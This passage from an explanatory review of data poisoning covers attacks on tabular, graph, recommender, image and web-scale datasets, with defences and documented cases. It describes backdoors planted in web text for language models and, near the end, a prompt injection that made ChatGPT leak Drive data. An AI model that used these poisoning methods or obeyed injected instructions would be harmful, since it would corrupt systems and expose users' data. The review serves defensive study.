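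Hub poisoning flips the labels of the rows that are closest, on average, to all the others. Across 49 datasets, it lowered TabPFN's mean accuracy from 0.854 to 0.828. The mean accuracy of XGBoost, trained on the same poisoned rows, fell further, from 0.828 to 0.782. Two other attacks change the features of the entire table. The next table gives results on 24 of the datasets, with losses in percentage points.

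| Model | Clean accuracy | Central rows relabelled | Values replaced by ranks | Main patterns shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 88.2% | 3.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 88.8% | 3.3 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| XGBoost | 86.3% | 4.8 | 7.6 | 11.1 |
| Small neural network | 85.0% | 2.8 | 4.3 | 10.2 |

The rank attack replaces each value with its rank within its column, so incomes of 20,000, 21,000 and 900,000 become 1, 2 and 3. The last attack divides the table into independent patterns of variation, then makes the strongest quarter of them ten times weaker and the rest ten times stronger.

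Biloš and colleagues compare the foundation models with the small neural network and conclude that relabelling and ranks exploit how TabPFN and TabICL predict. XGBoost's results make this harder to accept. XGBoost doesn't predict by voting or comparing averages, yet relabelling hurt it more than it hurt either foundation model, and ranks hurt it nearly as much as they hurt TabPFN.

XGBoost's drop in performance under the rank attack is odd. A tree only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold, so a change that keeps all rows in the same order should not affect it. Another attack, which took the cube root of each value, did not lower XGBoost's performance. The ranks of the context rows and the new rows were therefore probably on different scales. If so, the drop partly reflects a mismatch between training and test data. A third foundation model, Mitra, lost only 0.4 points under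 the rank attack because it converts values in a similar way before using them.

These attacks need far more access than most poisoning. Relabelling central rows requires control of the labels and a good view of the data. The other two attacks rewrite every row, and the last one alters new rows as well as the context. Those two also ignore column types, and anyone who opened the table would notice that the incomes had been replaced with 1, 2 and 3. They resemble a fault in data-preparation software more than poisoning by an outsider.

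### Making a table unlearnable

The owner of a table can rewrite every row before publishing it. The owner can therefore protect the table the way unlearnable images protect photographs, with changes that a model learns instead of the real content. *UTOPIA* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that noise designed for images works poorly on tables.

One reason is that image noise changes every number a little, and a table's categories can't change a little. Another is that models of tables usually rely on a few informative columns. In a photograph, thousands of tiny changes add up, but in a table most of them fall on columns that the model hardly uses. UTOPIA therefore treats columns differently according to how much they matter:

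1. Train a surrogate model on the clean table, and find pairs of numerical columns that are strongly correlated, such as income and credit limit.
2. In each pair, measure which column affects the surrogate's loss more.
3. Change the more influential column in the direction that raises the loss, which obscures the real connection with the label.
4. Change the other column in the direction that lowers the loss, which plants a false connection that is easy to learn.
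5. After each step, bring the numbers back within their limits and make sure that every category is a valid one.

He et al. altered every training row but limited numerical changes to 0.03 on the rescaled columns. The table shows accuracy on clean test rows for FT-Transformer and a plain neural network. The third row of figures gives the best result from five methods designed for images in each case.

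| Training data | Housing, FT-Transformer | Housing, plain network | Beans, FT-Transformer | Beans, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.6% | 86.7% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| Original unlearnable-image noise | 73.5% | 66.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% |
| Best image method | 58.5% | 63.0% | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| UTOPIA | 45.4% | 50.2% | 13.7% | 25.4% |

The housing data have two classes and the bean data have seven, so guessing would be right about 50% and 14% of the time. FT-Transformer did slightly worse than guessing on both, which means it had learned something false.

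The protection was weaker on models that He and colleagues hadn't used as surrogates. XGBoost reached 57% to 62% accuracy on the housing data, depending on the surrogate. The researchers also tested seven ways of breaking the protection. The most effective was generally mixup, which trains the model on blends of two rows and their labels. Mixup raised SAINT's accuracy on a set of speech measurements from 31% to 54%, still far below the 98% SAINT reached on clean data.

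None of the seven defences used the dependencies between columns. UTOPIA keeps each number within its limits, but it doesn't require a total to equal the sum of its parts. A developer could undo some of the changes by recalculating every column that follows from others, and look for the rest by comparing related columns. The method is also less convenient for the owner than image noise, because an honest analyst who calculates averages or correlations from the published table would get slightly wrong results.

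### Changing links in a graph

Some data consist mainly of connections, such as citations between papers or follows between accounts. A graph neural network classifies each item from its own features and those of its neighbours, often by averaging them. An attacker can change the links without altering any features.

Suppose a network gives papers on biology a value of +1 and papers on physics −1, then classifies each paper by the average of its own value and its neighbours'. A biology paper linked to three others on biology has an average of +1. If the attacker adds links to five physics papers, the average of the nine values falls to −0.11, and the network misclassifies the paper. For a paper with 30 biology neighbours, the attacker would need 32 false links. If the altered papers are in the training set, the network learns its weights from the distorted averages, which also makes its predictions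 for other papers worse.

A link in a graph either exists or doesn't, so an attacker can't change it slightly, but almost any single link is plausible. Choosing which links to change is difficult because even a citation graph of 2,500 papers has about 3.1 million possible pairs. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann presented Metattack, which calculates the gradient through training as if links could be fractional. It then adds or removes the whole link that it estimates will do the most damage, and repeats. The attack uses a surrogate model, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network. By changing a small share of the links, it could make graph networks less accurate than a simple model that ignores the links.

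Many of the defences that followed remove links between items with very different features. In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues tested seven popular defences with attacks designed for each one, and most gave little or no improvement over an undefended network. The original tests of these defences had used attacks that took no account of the defence.

When poisoning a graph, an attacker is often limited mainly by which links they can create. In a citation network, an author can cite any paper but can't make other authors cite theirs. On a social network, an attacker can open new accounts and link them to almost anyone.

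### Fake profiles in recommender systems

A recommender system learns from links between people and products, usually ratings. The attacker opens accounts, rates popular products the way ordinary customers do, and gives the highest rating to the product they want to promote.

The simplest recommender system predicts a customer's rating by averaging the ratings of the most similar users, called neighbours. If 15 genuine neighbours give a product 2 out of 5 and five fake ones give it 5, the prediction rises from 2 to 2.75. Fake profiles only work if they are similar enough to the customer to count as neighbours, so attackers design them to copy ordinary tastes.

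In 2004, Lam and Riedl tested such attacks on film ratings. Systems that compare users were much more vulnerable than systems that compare products by the ratings they receive. A year later, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues showed that comparing products isn't a reliable defence. Their fake profiles gave high ratings to the promoted product and to a few others that one group of customers likes, such as fans of horror films, so the system treated these products as similar. The attack worked on both kinds of system and required little knowledge of either.

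Every fake profile is a valid record, so checks on types and ranges don't detect it. The cost of each account limits the attacker, and a shop can raise that cost by accepting ratings only from people who have bought the product.

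## What does the attacker have to give up?

An attacker usually needs more samples or more computation to make poison harder to notice. Affecting more inputs usually requires more poison or access to those inputs. If the attacker has to buy a product before rating it, every fake profile also costs money.

### More poison or more visible poison

In the loan example, six mislabelled rows were enough to plant a backdoor. With correct labels, the attacker needed 1,214 rows, or 64 if they could also alter the other features. Which option is safest for the attacker depends on how the company checks its data. Suppose a reviewer recognises every mislabelled row they read, but only one in a hundred of the correctly labelled poison rows. The table gives the chance that the reviewer notices at least one poison row.

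| Poison | Reviewer reads 1% of the data | Reviewer reads all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mislabelled rows | 6% | 100% |
| 1,214 correctly labelled rows | 11% | almost 100% |
| 64 correctly labelled rows with altered features | 0.6% | 47% |

If the company checks only a sample of the rows, a few blatant rows are less likely to be caught than a thousand subtle ones. The 64 altered rows are the least likely to be caught in both cases, but to make them, the attacker has to know how the model scores an application.

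### One prediction or all of them

Alparslan changed a single prediction with one to five false rows. Attackers trying to lower a network's overall accuracy used about 3% poison, even when they knew the architecture and the training data, and the company would probably notice the drop. A backdoor affects many inputs with little poison, but the attacker has to get the trigger into each of them. This is easy for spammers who write their own messages, but harder for an attacker who has to play a sound near a stranger's phone. Nightshade is an intermediate case, since about a hundred pictures can spoil one concept and related ones without any access to the prompts.

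### Knowledge or computing

Optimised poison often fails on a model that differs from the surrogate. This matters less when developers fine-tune the same few public models. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attacker who collects many of these models and makes poison that collides with the target in all of them.

An attacker can also use more computation to make up for not knowing the victim's model. MetaPoison's images, which take a lot of computation to make, worked on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models the researchers couldn't inspect. Gradient matching, which needs much less computation, later succeeded against the same service. Some researchers have reduced the computation further by training a generator to imitate optimised poison, so that each new sample takes only one pass through the generator.

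### Labels, access and lasting effects

An attacker who controls the labels can make stronger poison, but usually needs a particular role to get that control. Cinà and colleagues distinguish companies that collect data and train the model themselves from those that outsource the training. A contractor who trains the model can change anything, but must first win the contract. Someone who posts photographs online needs no permission, but may have to make clean-label poison because others assign the labels.

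Poison in a pretraining dataset can affect every product built on the model, but only if its effect survives all the later stages. Poison added in the last stage is less likely to be undone, but it usually affects only one product.

The next table compares six kinds of attack. M marks a measured result, and J marks a judgement based on how the attack works. Unmarked entries follow from the attack's definition.

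| Attack | Poison needed | How each sample looks | What changes | Knowledge of the model | Control of labels | Computing | After more training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 35% of labels to cost forests 17 to 23 points (M) | Plainly wrong label (J) | All predictions | None | Needed | Almost none (J) | Probably fades (J) |
| False copy of a row | 1 to 5 rows in 2,400 (M) | Duplicate with a wrong label | One prediction (M) | None, but it rarely works on logistic regression (M) | Needed | Almost none (J) | Lasts while the row stays in the data (J) |
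| Image backdoor with false labels | 57 to 577 images in 600,000 (M) | Wrong label, sometimes a visible trigger (J) | Any input with the trigger (M) | None (M) | Needed | Almost none (J) | Weakens but may not disappear (M) |
| Gradient matching | 500 images in 50,000 (M) | Correct label, faint noise (J) | One prediction | A surrogate with the victim's architecture works best (M) | Not needed | Hours on a GPU (M) | Probably fades (J) |
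| Optimised availability attack | 3 samples per 100 clean ones to cost ResNet-18 14 points (M) | Can look unnatural (J) | All predictions | Architecture and training data | Depends on the attack | Up to several days (M) | Probably fades (J) |
| Backdoor in web text | 250 documents for gibberish (M) | Ordinary text with an odd part (J) | Any prompt with the trigger (M) | None | Comes with writing the text | Almost none (J) | Depends on the later training (M) |

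The amounts come from different datasets and goals, so they show rough scale and not a ranking.

### Checking labels against neighbours

A developer can make some of these attacks harder by checking the data before training. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed relabelling examples to match their nearest neighbours, as one of the defences against Timber does.

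They tested this on a linear classifier with 100 training examples, using data on breast tumours, handwritten digits and spam. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier flipped the most damaging labels one at a time. With 20% of labels flipped, the error rose to between 2.8 and 6 times its normal level. With the neighbour check, the error stayed close to normal on tumours and spam and was slightly above normal on digits.

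The check works well here because the most damaging flips tend to lie far from the boundary, where neighbouring points share a label. Closer to the boundary, examples of both classes mix, so the check misses some false labels and changes some true ones. On clean data, these changes slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy. Paudice and colleagues also needed a small set of trusted examples to choose the number of neighbours. They left for future work attackers who pick less obvious flips or place several false labels close together.

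A similar check undid only about a third of Timber's damage on the musk molecules, probably because many of the neighbours had false labels too. The check should catch many backdoor samples with false labels, because apart from the trigger they resemble another class, but clean-label poison has no false labels for it to correct.

### Searching for duplicates

Checking for exact duplicates caught every false copy in Alparslan's experiments, but it also flags genuine rows that happen to be identical. Many developers remove duplicates routinely, and an attacker can exploit the rule they use. If the software deletes every copy, the attacker can get a genuine example removed by adding a mislabelled duplicate of it. If the software keeps one copy at random, the genuine example survives half the time.

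*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) uses this to find out whether a particular example was in the training data. If it was, the software deletes both the example and the planted duplicate. If it wasn't, the duplicate stays and the model learns the false label, which the attacker can detect by querying the finished model.

The same work extends the attack to software that also removes near-duplicates. The attacker makes several altered images whose embeddings each have a cosine of $\alpha$ with the target's embedding but only $\alpha^2$ with one another. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the cosine between two altered images is about 0.90, so software with a threshold of 0.93 would match each altered image to the target but not to the others. In most targeted attacks the target is a future input and isn't in the training data, so the software would keep all the altered images.

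### Looking for outliers in embeddings

Backdoor poison can look ordinary in the raw data and still stand out inside the network, because training strengthens the features that respond to the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find it:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the examples with one label, compute their embeddings, and subtract the average embedding.
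3. Find the direction in which these embeddings vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on the rest.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to one class. The method usually removed all or nearly all of the poison. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poison images remained, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% of a clean network.

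The developer has to guess the maximum number of poison images, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. If the guess is 500, the method removes 7,500 images from the ten classes. At least 7,000 of these, or 14% of the original dataset, are clean. Accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93%, but CIFAR-10 has plenty of similar images. In a smaller dataset, the method might remove the only examples of something rare.

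Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the poison if its average embedding is far enough from the clean average. If $q$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the embeddings in any direction, a sufficient distance is

$$\sigma\sqrt{6/q}.$$

This distance is about $8\sigma$ for 10% poison, $24\sigma$ for 1% and $77\sigma$ for 0.1%. The method may work at shorter distances, but the formula suggests why small amounts of poison are harder to find. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that an attacker can defeat such filters by placing poison samples close to one another or optimising them to avoid detection.

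### Filtering odd text

A perplexity filter ranks training texts by how unpredictable they are to a language model, and the developer inspects or removes the least predictable ones. It should catch documents full of random tokens, like those in the gibberish backdoor. It is less useful against triggers such as a year or a file path, because these also appear in normal text.

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace and colleagues tested such a filter on poison they had made by choosing words with a gradient. The filter easily found some of the poison, but finding most of it meant inspecting a large part of the training data. A developer who removes all of that text without reading it loses many genuine examples, probably including slang, names and technical writing.

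Stopping training early worked better. The attack's success rate rose slowly during training, so a shorter run gave the model less time to learn the poison, but it also made the model somewhat less accurate.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phantom Transfer* poisoned text that survived the data-level defences they tested and affected several different models. They therefore advise developers to audit the trained model as well.

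### Augmentation

Augmentation changes training images at random, so the defender doesn't have to decide which ones are poisoned. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, turned to it partly because filters for unusual features had failed on networks trained from scratch. They compared several methods, including mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels by area. Another method, MaxUp, makes several versions of each image, here with random patches blacked out, and trains on the one with the highest loss.

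The table shows how well gradient matching worked against ResNet-18 networks when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. In the third column, the attacker knew which defence the victim used and prepared for it. Differentially private training limits the influence of each example by adding noise to the gradients.

| Defence | Attack success | Success if the attacker adapts | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
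| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with blacked-out patches | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Differentially private training, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Mixup and CutMix reduced accuracy by less than one point, but an adapted attack still succeeded against them most of the time. MaxUp protected much better but reduced accuracy by six points, so the title's claim of no trade-off holds only for the weaker defences. Each success rate comes from about 20 attacks, so the adapted attack's lower success rate against CutMix could be due to chance.

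Results for backdoors were different. When the researchers put a small patch on every image in the target class, mixup left the attack's success rate at 100%, while CutMix lowered it to 36% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. When they patched only 10% of that class, mixup lowered the success rate from 57% to 42%, and CutMix lowered it to 23%. Mixup blends the whole patch into the new image, whereas CutMix can cut the patch apart. A trigger spread over the whole image would probably survive CutMix better.

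### A guarantee by majority vote

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that attackers can adapt to defences like these, often with little effort. A certified defence instead guarantees that a prediction stays the same under any attack up to a certain size. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by splitting the training data among models that vote, as Anisetti and colleagues did with forests. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of, say, 250 parts, based only on the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by 250.

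Suppose a label wins by 170 votes to 80. A poison sample that the attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. Changing 45 votes from the winner to the runner-up gives 125 each. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two vote counts, the prediction therefore tolerates about

$$\frac{n_1-n_2}{2} = \frac{170-80}{2} = 45$$

added samples, or 44 if the rule for ties favours the runner-up. Deleting an example also counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because the new version may go to a different part, so the same lead tolerates only 22 altered examples.

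The guarantee holds whatever the samples contain and however the attacker made them. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it extends to backdoors if the trigger alone wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the original prediction was correct.

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. The last column below shows how many images an attacker can add or delete with half of the test images still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

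| Data and number of models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,200 models | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, 3,000 models | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs, 50 models | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 models | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 models | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

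Tran and colleagues' network, trained on all of clean CIFAR-10, was 92.7% accurate. The defense that protects against nine poison images is more than 20 points less accurate, although part of the gap may be due to the different architecture. Gradient matching typically uses 500 poison images on that dataset, far more than the nine the guarantee covers. The real protection is probably better than the guarantee, because the calculation assumes that a single poison image gives the attacker full control over the vote of the model trained on it.

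The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's version with 250 models was 90.3% accurate and tolerated 124 false labels by the same measure.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each example in several models, but Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the gain as slight. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Further progress would then have to come mostly from models that need fewer examples, rather than from better voting. The developer also has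 to run every model for each prediction, which would take a lot of computation with large language models.

### Buying a share of a web dataset

An attacker must first get poison into the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined the cost of doing this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer downloads different pictures from the ones the dataset's creators collected.

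At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by spending $60 a year on domains that host them. With $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of it, and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller dataset of faces. The researchers bought some of these domains and recorded the requests without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

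An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so they have to look for pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training one model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

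A developer can prevent split-view poisoning by comparing each picture's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, with the hash of the original. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But the three datasets in their comparison that were published in 2023 or later had no hashes.

The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. A developer who insisted on a match would lose 1.8 million available pictures. Hashes that ignore small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a different picture that still matches.

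### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train models on snapshots of the site. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. The false text would stay in that snapshot even if an editor removed it from the site minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues estimated when the software would copy each article, usually to within about half an hour, and measured how long editors took to undo bad edits. They calculated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles, the estimate Souly and colleagues cite. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would alter a much smaller share of articles because of bans and limits on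 editing.

Researchers proposed to Wikipedia that it copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors. The delay would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. General web crawls are harder to protect because they have neither a trusted original nor editors to correct them.

### Documented cases

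Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which organisations feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Well-documented cases are rare, though. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. This is reassuring about split-view poisoning up to 2022, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

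The best-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations with the public and began to repeat offensive statements in 2016. Cinà and colleagues mention similar failures of a Chinese and a Korean chatbot. In these cases users supplied the training data, which counts as poisoning if they meant to corrupt the chatbot.

Some other examples are less clear. Cinà and colleagues also count an attack on search suggestions and one on Google's image search, in which extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers". False labels can change search results without changing a trained model, so the image search attack may not have involved training. Goldblum and colleagues list the manipulation of commercial spam filters, but the work they cite is an experiment on SpamBayes by Nelson and colleagues, not a criminal attack. Paudice and colleagues mention real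 attacks on spam filters and antivirus software without separating poisoning from evasion.

A chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it has just retrieved, so a citation doesn't establish that the page was in the training data or changed what the model learned. For example, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cited sites in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the network as an attempt to make AI models repeat propaganda. An ExecutiveGov article promoting a defence conference summarises both reports.

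The same article describes an experiment in which hidden instructions in outside content made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. This is prompt injection, which works on a model that nobody has poisoned. If a chatbot only retrieves false content, its operator can fix the problem by blocking the website, but if the model learned the content in training, the developer has to retrain it.
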